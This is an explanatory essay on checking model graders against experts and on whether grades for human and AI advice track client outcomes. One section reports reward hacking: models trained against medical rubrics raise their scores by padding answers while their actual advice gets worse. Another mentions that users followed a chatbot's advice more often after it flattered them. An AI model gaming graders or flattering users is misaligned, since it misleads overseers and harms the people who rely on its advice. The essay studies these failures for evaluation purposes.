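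Model graders can also be too strict. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test of consultations about a cancer of the nose and throat, physicians checked GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. The model marked as met only 51.8% of the criteria that the physicians considered met, but it marked as unmet 85.8% of those they considered unmet. Overall agreement was 70.5%. The same model had agreed with a panel of stronger models on 92% of criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test. The tasks were different, but the gap is a good reason to check a grader against people as well as other models.

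Rules that differ between countries cause another problem. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with two Japanese versions of each rubric, a plain translation and one that physicians had adapted to Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. They also changed on 7.3% of the criteria with identical wording, but those changes were noise.

One user had chest pain, and the translated rubric, from a Brazilian case, required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. The grader applied this rule as written, so none of the 54 answers met the criterion, though most correctly gave the Japanese number, 119. Under the adapted rubric, 48 of the 54 met the corresponding criterion. Most systems kept roughly the same rank under both rubrics, so the problem would have been hard to spot from the final rankings.

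Changes in the law create the same risk. If a criterion reads only "gives the correct arrears threshold", a model grader may apply the old two-month rule it learned in training and fail an answer that gives the new one.

### Checking the grader against experts

A quick test can reveal a hopeless grader or rubric before anyone pays for a full check. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes on a patient and then wrote a rubric. The researchers had a model apply the rubric three times to see whether it scored the clinician's favourite higher. If a grader passes a test like this, the evaluator can go on to the full procedure:

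1. Draw answers from every system, and verdicts on every kind of criterion, including those with negative points and those about omissions.
2. Have two experts mark them independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts or the systems' names.
3. Compare the grader with each expert, and the experts with each other, on the same verdicts. Akyürek and colleagues did this for PRBench, and it avoids the unfair comparison in the Japanese study.
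4. Count wrong passes and wrong fails separately, for each system and each kind of criterion. A grader that is lenient with only one system will distort the ranking.
5. Check critical failures on their own.
6. Repeat the check whenever the grader or the system under test changes.

The last step matters even if only the system is new, because a new version may write in ways that the old check didn't cover. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the grader stayed the same while the model it graded was trained. Early in training, the three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited the model with meeting. By the end, they rejected 65%.

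Step 5 is necessary because critical failures are rare. Suppose experts and a model grader both mark 1,000 answers:

| | Experts find a critical failure | Experts find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader finds one | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Grader finds none | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The grader and the expert agree on 950 of 1,000 answers, or 95%, but the grader misses 20 of the 40 critical failures. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the expert on 96%. Kappa is 0.42, which gives some sign of the problem, but the number to publish is the share of critical failures that the grader caught, which is 50%.

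To discover this, experts can read just the 50 answers out of 1,000 that the grader failed and a random fifth of the 950 that it passed. If they confirm 20 failures in the first group and find four in the second, the evaluator can estimate that the grader missed about 20 failures among the 950. At the lawyers' speed above, two experts would need a total of 38 hours for these 240 answers. At $125 an hour, that would cost about $4,700, far more than using the model to grade the whole benchmark.

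The estimate is rough because the sample contains only four missed failures. The true share of failures that the grader catches could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. To get a tighter figure, the evaluator can create failures by deleting the most important warning from each of 100 sound answers. If the grader catches 90 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. These artificial failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so they should supplement the random sample rather than replace it.

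A grader that catches only half of the critical failures can still mark the ordinary criteria, but experts, or a second model that has passed its own check, should look for the critical failures.

### Training the adviser against the rubric

Developers use rubrics and model graders to train AI systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. After a few hundred rounds, the model has learned to do whatever raises the score, even if that doesn't improve the advice.

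In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training had not used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the consensus criteria for that case, one of which is not to bury the referral in a long text.

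This happens for the same reason that Answer A came out ahead for the man with the mortgage. An answer can make up for missing the most important point by collecting easy ones. Before training the model, the researchers showed this by editing its answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the average score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the score by about one point. Evaluators can run the same test on their own rubrics. If deleting the key advice barely changes the score, the rubric isn't ready to use.

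Yang and colleagues tracked a larger model, Qwen3-8B, through 600 steps of training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to HealthBench Hard. Both graders' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A constant difference in severity between the graders can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

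Mahmoud and colleagues show that a better grader isn't enough. They trained a model using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained version scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out.

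Models gave the final verdicts in all three experiments, so the link to human judgement is indirect. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts. Blind comparisons by practising doctors, such as those that four physicians made for *CLR-voyance* (2026), test more directly whether training has improved the advice.

Researchers have tried several remedies, with partial success:

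| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a stronger grader | The share of newly credited criteria that stronger models rejected stayed at 15–21%, instead of rising from 39% to 65% |
| Ignore a random half of the criteria at each step | Late in training, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench Hard was 30.1%, up from 28.2% without the change |
| Group related criteria and give credit only if all are met and the answer avoids a stated failure | Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria, up from 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1 |
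| Have doctors edit draft rubrics | In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on the edited rubrics scored higher on HealthBench than models trained on the drafts |

Stopping training early also helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training grader's score gave no sign that training should stop.

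An evaluator who only tests finished systems may not know whether a developer trained against a public rubric or a similar one, so it is wise to keep some cases and criteria private, as Akyürek and colleagues do with part of PRBench, and to avoid the grader that the developer used in training. If a new version of a system scores higher on the public criteria but not on the private ones, experts should compare its answers with the old version's without consulting the rubric.

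## Whether quality scores track outcomes for clients of human advisers

Checking a model grader against experts shows only whether it grades as they do. Agreement with experts benefits clients if the advice experts prefer also leaves clients better off, for example by helping them keep a home they would otherwise have lost. Auditors have graded human advisers for more than thirty years, but few researchers have compared the grades with what happened to the clients.

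### One pilot, four measures

The legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999 is the best available evidence because its researchers measured the same organisations' work in several ways. According to *Contesting Professionalism*, 43 of the 143 organisations were agencies whose advisers were almost all non-lawyers, and nearly all the others were solicitors' firms. Peer reviewers graded 718 files, and 867 clients returned usable surveys. Advisers also filled in a form for each case they closed, choosing its result from a list, which produced data on 82,705 cases.

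| Measure | Non-lawyer agencies | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Files graded above threshold competence | 41% | 24% |
| Files graded below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 76% | 70% |
| Cases where the client received a lump sum, or new or higher regular payments | 12–13% for each | 2–3% for each |
| Cases where the client received or kept property, such as a home | 7% | 1% |
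| Cases where the adviser stopped someone else's action, such as enforcement of a debt | 8% | 4% |

The agencies did better on every measure except the share of files below the threshold. Part of their lead in results could have come from differences in the work they did, so the researchers adjusted for problem type, time spent, the client's age, sex, ethnicity and marital status, and a few other factors. Solicitors were still about a quarter as likely as the agencies to win money for the client in a benefits case, and about half as likely in an employment case. Results in housing cases were mixed.

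The visits by anonymous model clients suggested the opposite. Peer reviewers had more concerns about the advice from agencies than about the advice from solicitors. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 40 visits, 12 of them to agencies. If a quarter of the visits to solicitors had raised concerns, two-thirds of the visits to agencies would have had to do so for the difference to be significant.

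Both findings may be right. Model clients saw whoever gave the first interview, often a volunteer if they went to an agency. The files mostly recorded the work of specialists funded by the contract. So an organisation's grade can depend on which part of its work the grader sees.

The visits also revealed difficulties in getting advice that no file would show. Five of the 33 solicitors' firms turned the model client away. All 12 agencies saw the client, but five did so only after the client persisted through long queues, closed offices or a refusal to make appointments. Many real clients would have given up, and they would appear in neither the grades nor the results.

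### What the recorded results leave out

At most about 10% of the solicitors' cases and 40% of the agencies' cases had any of the results in the table. Much of the work was advice alone, which can be excellent without producing a result to record.

Advisers reported their own results, and only those achieved by the time the case left the contract. A solicitor could take a housing case to court under a separate legal aid scheme that paid more. If the tenant then won damages for disrepair, the pilot's figures probably did not include the win. The agencies could not normally conduct litigation, so fewer of their results would have been left out this way.

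The agencies' clients also differed from the solicitors'. Challenges over benefits made up 56% of the agencies' benefits work but 28% of the solicitors'. Most of the solicitors' benefits clients wanted a check on what they could claim. Someone who wins a challenge usually gets money, while someone who asks for a check may already be receiving everything they are due. Adjusting for the type of problem should remove much of this difference. But 20% of the agencies' clients had a disability or health problem, against 11% of the solicitors'. The researchers don't list disability among the factors they adjusted for. If disabled clients were more likely to have unclaimed benefits, the agencies would look more effective than they were.

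### From group averages to single files

Suppose the results were complete and the clients alike. The agencies' higher grades and better results still would not prove that a better-graded file predicts a better result. In this invented example, each group has 100 files:

| | Higher-graded files with a good result | Lower-graded files with a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
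| Solicitors | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Both together | 9 of 60 (15%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |

The agencies have more high grades and more good results, but within each group, clients with higher-graded files do no better than those with lower-graded files. The pattern in the bottom row appears only because the agencies do better for some other reason, such as having more time per case. In the pilot, the agencies typically spent at least two and a half hours longer on comparable cases.

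The pilot linked grades to results file by file in a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with the grade while holding the others constant. The researchers used it to check whether the agencies' better grades merely reflected longer hours or different work. They also included other factors that had a statistically significant relationship with the grades, including whether the client had a positive financial result.

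So grades and financial results were related, but *Contesting Professionalism* does not give the strength or even the direction of the relationship. It refers readers to a 237-page final report, Moorhead, Sherr and colleagues' *Quality and Cost* (2001), for the full study. Presumably, files with a good result tended to get higher grades. Even then, there are at least three possible reasons:

- Good advice helped clients win money.
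- Strong cases were easier both to advise on and to win.
- Reviewers saw the result in the closed file and marked the advice up because of it, as doctors do when they know how a patient fared.

The reviewers' form made the last of these more likely, because reviewers had to judge how effective the adviser's letters, telephone calls and negotiations had been "in achieving what the client reasonably wanted/needed". They could hardly do so without considering the result, so the grade partly measured the outcome. An auditor who wants to test whether grades predict outcomes should exclude such questions from the grade.

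The regression suggests that the reviewers were grading more than results, because the agencies kept their lead among cases with the same financial result. But its estimates seem sensitive to the choice of factors. Before adjustment, a quarter of each group's files fell below threshold competence, but after adjustment, the odds of doing so were roughly five to six times as high for solicitors as for agencies.

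The pilot could have provided a stronger test. The researchers randomly assigned the solicitors' firms to three payment schemes, so the three groups should have had similar clients. The firms that received a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases did the poorest work. If their clients had also had the worst results, differences between clients would have been an unlikely explanation. But *Contesting Professionalism* compares results only between solicitors and agencies. The National Audit Office (2002) reported that the Legal Services Commission, which by then ran legal aid, was still researching how the quality of advice related to the client's outcome.

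Genn and Genn's 1989 study of tribunals, which *Contesting Professionalism* reviews, offers some indirect support for a link between quality scores and outcomes, although nobody in the study graded the advice. It found that specialists improved clients' chances most, whether or not they were lawyers. Specialist non-lawyers made the greatest difference in benefits cases, and lawyers did so in employment cases. Reviewers who grade advice also value specialist knowledge, so they are probably rewarding something that helps clients win.

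### What clients can and cannot judge

Clients could fill the gap if they could tell when advice was good. They do notice how advisers treat them. In the pilot's survey, 71% of the agencies' clients gave their adviser the top rating for listening, compared with 59% of the solicitors' clients. For paying attention to emotional concerns, the figures were 69% and 56%. But most clients rated their advisers generously. More than half of the solicitors' clients chose the top rating on nine of the ten questions, which makes it hard to identify the weaker advisers.

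Researchers disagree about why legal clients are so satisfied. In *What clients know* (2003), Moorhead and colleagues thought it unlikely that a lawyer could seem caring while staying disengaged. Melville, Stephen and colleagues take the opposite view in *He did everything he possibly could for me…* (2012). They interviewed 30 people who had made medical negligence claims through one firm in northern England, and compared their accounts with the firm's files. They concluded that the lawyers were very good at deflecting clients' dissatisfaction onto other people involved in the claim.

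The files also differed from the clients' accounts of how they had found the firm. Most clients said they had asked friends or family or searched online, but the files recorded only five referrals from friends or family and 14 from other law firms, nine of which belonged to a scheme that paid them for referrals. The firm decided which clients the researchers could contact and was reluctant to include some of the unhappy ones, so the interviews can't show how common satisfaction was. They do suggest that a client's opinion of a lawyer may depend on how the lawyer explains a disappointing result.

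The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, compared clients' opinions with expert grades of the same advice. Its *REP 279 Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012) covers 64 people who chose their own financial advisers and shared the advice with ASIC. ASIC graded each piece of advice against benchmarks it had developed with a panel of 12 experts, including people from the industry and a consumer representative. It rated two pieces good, 37 adequate and 25 poor. According to a news report on InvestSMART, 86% of the clients called their advice good and 5% called it poor.

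Comparing the 86% of clients who called their advice good with the 3% whose advice ASIC rated good exaggerates the disagreement, because many clients may have used "good" for advice that ASIC would call adequate. The 25 clients whose advice ASIC rated poor give a fairer comparison. About 55 of the 64 clients called their advice good, so about nine did not. Even if all nine were among the 25, the other 16 still thought that poor advice was good.

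An adviser's confidence and friendliness influenced clients' opinions more than the advice's likely effect on their finances did, according to ASIC's annual report. Professional Planner's *Consumers can’t tell good advice from bad* (2012) adds that clients also judged advice by whether the adviser seemed to ask the right questions, and that some had not read the written advice properly. ASIC found that the adviser had investigated the client's circumstances poorly in 16 cases, and it graded the advice poor overall in 15 of them. Clients may not know when an adviser has failed to ask a necessary question.

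In *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13*, Kell (2012) told an audience of advisers that some clients who got better advice rated it lower than other clients rated poor advice. The clients who got the better advice had been told by their advisers that their goals were unrealistic and that they needed to save more or work longer.

ASIC's study is strong evidence against using client satisfaction as a substitute for expert grades. It does not show that the grades predict a more comfortable retirement, because the researchers compared clients' opinions of the advice with experts' opinions and did not track how long the clients' money lasted.

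### Trials of an offer of debt advice

A randomised trial avoids the problem of different clients, because chance decides who is offered help. Pleasence and Balmer (2007), in *Changing Fortunes*, recruited 402 people with debt problems from 16 Jobcentres in England and Wales. None had obtained formal advice. The researchers invited one group to take telephone advice from National Debtline, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Improvement in financial circumstances with debt advice provision* (2006).

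Twenty weeks later, 234 people were still in the trial. Those who had received the offer were not statistically significantly more likely than the others to have resolved their debt problems, but they were significantly more likely to say their finances had improved. They also seemed to know more about their finances and to focus more on urgent debts, but those differences could have been due to chance. The registry entry gives the main outcome as the share of people without a debt problem after 12 months, and 20 weeks may have been too soon to see a difference in it.

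The trial might have missed even a large benefit, because few people are likely to take up an unsolicited offer of debt advice. Suppose 30% of people resolve their debts without advice and 50% do so with it. If one in five accepts the offer, the rate for everyone who received it is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

A trial needs about 2,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 34%. This trial ended with roughly 117 in each group, if both groups lost equal numbers of people. If everyone had accepted the offer, about 90 in each group would have been enough.

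*Investigating the Role of Debt Advice on Borrowers' Well-being* (Fumagalli, Lynn and Muñoz-Bugarin, 2021) reports a larger and longer trial, funded by the Money and Pensions Service and its predecessor. The researchers identified 1,939 over-indebted people in Britain who had not sought formal advice in the previous six months. In early 2017, a randomly chosen group received a series of letters, emails and texts encouraging them to get advice, and some also received a phone call. The others received nothing. The researchers had data on 1,081 people after about seven months and 659 after about 19 months.

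| Effect of the encouragement | After about 7 months | After about 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| Share who sought formal debt advice | −0.8 points (p = 0.71) | +1.5 points (p = 0.62) |
| Share who sought informal advice, for example from friends | +5.4 points (p = 0.05) | +5.7 points (p = 0.10) |
| Happiness score | +0.27 (p = 0.10) | +0.40 (p = 0.07) |
| Score for feeling that life is worthwhile | +0.17 (p = 0.28) | +0.40 (p = 0.06) |

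The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the encouragement had no effect. The gains in well-being are suggestive at best, especially because the researchers tested many outcomes. People who received the encouragement also reported larger debts and more financial difficulties. If both effects are real, whether an evaluator judged the encouragement a success would depend on whether they measured well-being or debt.

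Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of advice itself by dividing the effect of the offer by the increase in take-up. Here, dividing the 0.40 gain in happiness by the 5.7-percentage-point increase in informal advice implies that talking to a friend raised happiness by seven points on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10, which is too large to believe. Either chance inflated the gain or the letters made people happier in some other way. The calculation is meaningless for formal advice because take-up hardly changed. The Money and Pensions Service's *Understanding the long-term impact of debt advice* acknowledges that the trial cannot measure the effect of formal advice.

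Comparisons of people who sought advice with people who did not are less reliable, though their results often look more encouraging. In one survey summarised by the Money and Pensions Service, people with unmanageable debts who sought advice were 93% more likely to have escaped them within 12 months, but they may also have been more determined to solve the problem. Such comparisons can also make advice look less effective than it is, since people who seek formal advice tend to be in the worst financial difficulty. *The Long-Term Impact of Debt Advice on Low Income Households* (Orton, 2010) avoided comparing different groups by interviewing 53 debt advice clients every year. Such interviews can show how people's lives changed, but not how they would have changed without the advice.

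### Testing better advice against worse

Nobody in either debt trial graded what the advisers said. Even if everyone had accepted the offer of advice, the trials would have compared advice with no advice, so neither a benefit nor the lack of one would have shown whether clients do better with higher-graded advice.

To test whether advisers' grades predict client outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign clients to advisers with different grades. Recruiting only people who already want help would largely solve the problem of people not taking up the advice they are offered. Sending clients to a failing adviser would be unethical, but an agency could compare advisers who had just reached threshold competence with those a level above. It would need many advisers at each level, because individual advisers also differ in ways the grades don't capture. Whoever recorded the outcomes should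 not know the advisers' grades.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 60% of tenants keep their homes with a competent adviser and 65% do with a better one, researchers would need about 1,500 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably need more, since clients of the same adviser tend to have similar results.

A weak correlation between grades and outcomes would not prove that the grades were useless. Random error in either measure hides part of the true relationship:

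observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grade × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between advice quality and client outcomes is 0.5. A single grade might have a reliability of 0.46, as reviews of diabetes care did, and an outcome that depends heavily on luck might have a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would then be only 0.5 × √(0.46 × 0.3), or about 0.19. Auditors should estimate both reliabilities before looking at the correlation, because otherwise they could blame any disappointing result on noise.

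### The dispute over outcomes

One argument for judging advisers by outcomes is that clients come for a result rather than a well-constructed file. Outcomes are also a check on a profession's habits. In the pilot, solicitors simply challenged whether the client owed the money in 31% of their debt cases, compared with 4% for the agencies, which concentrated on rescheduling debts. Following the clients could show which approach left them with less debt. *Contesting Professionalism* calls the differences in results "persuasive evidence of differences in quality", although it relies mainly on peer review for a fuller picture.

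Opponents of judging advisers by outcomes object that advisers control the advice but not what happens next. Of the 30 claimants whom Melville and colleagues interviewed, 14 had withdrawn on their lawyer's advice. Telling a client early that a claim is hopeless can be excellent advice, but the withdrawn claim would count as a loss. The 16 who settled got money, though an apology or an explanation may have mattered as much to them. Judging lawyers by their results would also reward them for avoiding difficult cases. The firm in that study already mostly took clients who had serious injuries and a reasonable chance of winning.

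Alison Maynard, an Australian financial ombudsman quoted by Professional Planner, described the usual professional standard as "reasonable advice in terms of the law and good industry practice". This standard is fairer than outcomes for judging one adviser or one file, but only outcomes can test whether good practice helps clients. If, over thousands of cases, tenants whose advisers checked the date of the notice kept their homes no more often than similar tenants whose advisers did not, auditors should reconsider how much weight to give that check.

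Auditors of human advice have rarely had enough cases to do this. The pilot's 718 graded files covered five areas of law, an average of about 144 files per area. If a fifth of the files in one area failed a criterion, and 7% of the clients in those files received or kept property, the researchers would have had two such results to compare with the rest.

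## Testing whether scores for AI advice track what happens to clients

An AI system that thousands of people consult could provide the cases that auditors of human advice have lacked. Researchers have started to study what people do with AI advice as well as its content. Their results suggest that much better answers can make little measurable difference to the people who receive them.

### From a good answer to a good outcome

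AI advice will help the man with mortgage arrears only if several steps succeed in sequence, and a rubric score measures only some of them.

| What has to happen | What a rubric score covers |
|---|---|
| He gives the facts, including the hearing on 14 May | Only whether the system asks, and only if the test lets it |
| The answer is right | Covered directly |
| He understands it | Partly, if graders judge clarity |
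| He believes it | Not covered |
| He acts on it by going to court with a realistic offer | Not covered, though criteria can reward clear steps |
| The action works and the judge gives him time to pay | Only the experts' opinion of what usually works |

Suppose 70% of clients like him give the facts, 90% of those get a right answer, 80% of those understand it, 90% of those believe it, 75% of those act on it, and the action works for 60% of those. Multiplying these figures shows that the advice works for about 20% of clients. A system whose answers were right 99% of the time would raise this to only 22%. If it also asked about hearings, so that 95% of clients gave the facts, the figure would be 30%. A test whose questions already include the facts would measure the gain from accuracy but not the larger gain from asking.

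### Real people and simulated ones

Many evaluators use a model to play the client. The LexPilot researchers checked that theirs answered questions correctly, but that check doesn't show whether real clients would answer in the same way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on 165 airline and shopping customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They had 451 people and 31 models play the customer, and the same customer service agent, running on GPT-5.2, dealt with all of them.

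The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the role, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one. These models were easier to deal with than people. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. The simulators also tended to give all the details at once, and to suggest an alternative when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling to follow the role-play instructions.

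More capable models do not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, GPT-4o scored 71 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72. The best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. When the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other research that also found simulated users too cooperative and too orderly.

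The gap could well be larger for advice. Participants in the customer service study worked from written instructions, so they knew which facts mattered and had nothing to lose. A tenant afraid of eviction has neither advantage. But Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other settings, so evaluators of advice need to run their own comparison.

A simulator that volunteers facts inflates success rates most for systems that don't ask for them, so it can change how systems rank. Suppose one system always asks when the notice came and advises 85% of tenants correctly, whether they are real or simulated. Another never asks, and is right for 90% of simulated tenants, who mention the date anyway, but for only 60% of real ones. The second system would score higher in simulation even though the first gives real tenants better advice. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing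 systems broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking changes.

The study also compared τ-bench's automatic pass-or-fail score with the customers' judgement. Customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations scored as fails, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those scored as passes. Some of the disagreement may come from customers' mistakes and some from the benchmark's known faults.

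Health advice raises the same problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. It also cites a test on written cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failure rates to how testers posed the questions. Clinicians reviewed the study's reworded cases, but no patients took part, so the study can show that the failure rate depends on the format but not which format is closest to what a frightened person types.

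### Understanding and believing

An answer that experts prefer may be harder to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three systems, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople tended to find the ChatGPT answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so a rubric that favours long answers may reward ones that are harder to follow. The group was tiny, though, and its average age was about 25. The laypeople also rated how easy the answers were to understand, which doesn't show whether they had understood them.

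People's opinions of an adviser are also a poor guide to whether they will believe its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as well. Few people in this research adopted advice that came with bad reasons, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). But a client who is told that a court has set a deadline may find it harder to tell good reasons from bad than someone thinking about a moral dilemma.

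The way a product presents advice can matter too. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and America faced four scenarios designed to provoke common errors of judgement, such as spending more to justify money already spent. A random quarter had no AI help. The others had to click for advice, saw it automatically, or saw advice that prompted them to reflect. The advice could reduce the errors, but by how much depended on the design and the type of error. An evaluator who grades only the text of the advice would miss such differences.

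### Following advice without feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial that followed people for longer (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

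Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which received advice about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. People were not much more cautious when the stakes were higher. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Following the advice did not leave participants better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, and by the second survey there was no detectable difference. However, well-being is a broad measure, and 20 minutes of careers advice could help someone get an interview without changing their well-being. The control group also received advice, so the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than none.

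People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the difference was at least as large in the control group, which got advice about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, or perhaps they just give more positive answers to surveys. A validation study that compared followers with non-followers would wrongly credit the advice with such a difference.

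In randomly chosen conversations, the researchers also had GPT-4o give actionable advice, follow extra safety instructions or use personal details that the participant had supplied. Only the use of personal details reliably increased the share of people who followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Hagan's rubric for public legal advice rewards actionability, but telling GPT-4o to give actionable advice did not lead more people to follow it. This is weak evidence against the criterion because the instruction changed the advice only slightly.

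In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot had flattered them. So the share of clients who follow a system's advice can't serve as a measure of the advice's quality.

The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. A newer model may well give better personal advice, but the trial didn't grade the quality of the advice, so we can't use its results to estimate how much users would benefit from higher-scoring advice. A separate model replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial couldn't measure the effects of dangerous advice.

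### Better records and similar recoveries in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has come closest to measuring both quality and outcomes. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious concerns. Because the tool advises clinicians rather than patients, its results are only indirect evidence about systems that advise the public.

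*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had no follow-up answer for about 60% of the visits. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

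When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the records instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 13%. One possible reason is that clinicians had learned to write notes that one model rated well, and another model also rated those notes well.

The later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was better designed to measure outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Independent family doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

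The doctors gave higher ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool could have had a worthwhile benefit or no effect.

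There are several ways to explain how the records could improve so clearly while the outcomes did not:

- Clinicians often didn't act on the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%.
- Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which might improve the record more than the care.
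- Most patients would have recovered anyway, so there were few failures to prevent.
- The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%.

Suppose a 13% drop in treatment errors, as in the earlier study, led to a 13% drop in treatment failures, from 2% to 1.74%. Using the trial's own adjustment for patients who share a clinician, researchers would need about 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The trial therefore doesn't show that the doctors' ratings were measuring the wrong thing, but it does show that a clear improvement in ratings is not enough to establish an improvement in health.

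The earlier study suggests that coaching clinicians can change how much of the tool's advice they use. At first, clinicians with the tool left a serious warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those who never saw the warnings. After Penda introduced coaching and feedback, their rate fell to 20%. A newer model might have better medical knowledge than GPT-4o, but clinicians would still have to act on its advice.

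### Tools for legal and debt advisers

Evaluations of similar tools in British advice agencies have focused on the advisers. Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities, developed an assistant called Caddy that uses approved sources to draft answers to advisers' questions. A supervisor checks every draft, and the client always speaks to a human. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices that measured accuracy, time saved and advisers' feedback.

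*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, by the debt charity Money Advice Trust, describes a tool that drafts letters to clients after a call, setting out their next steps. Two pilots produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These figures are useful to a manager, but they don't show whether clients took the next steps. The charity could find out by randomly choosing which clients get an AI-drafted letter and calling both groups a month later.

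### A validation study for a rubric

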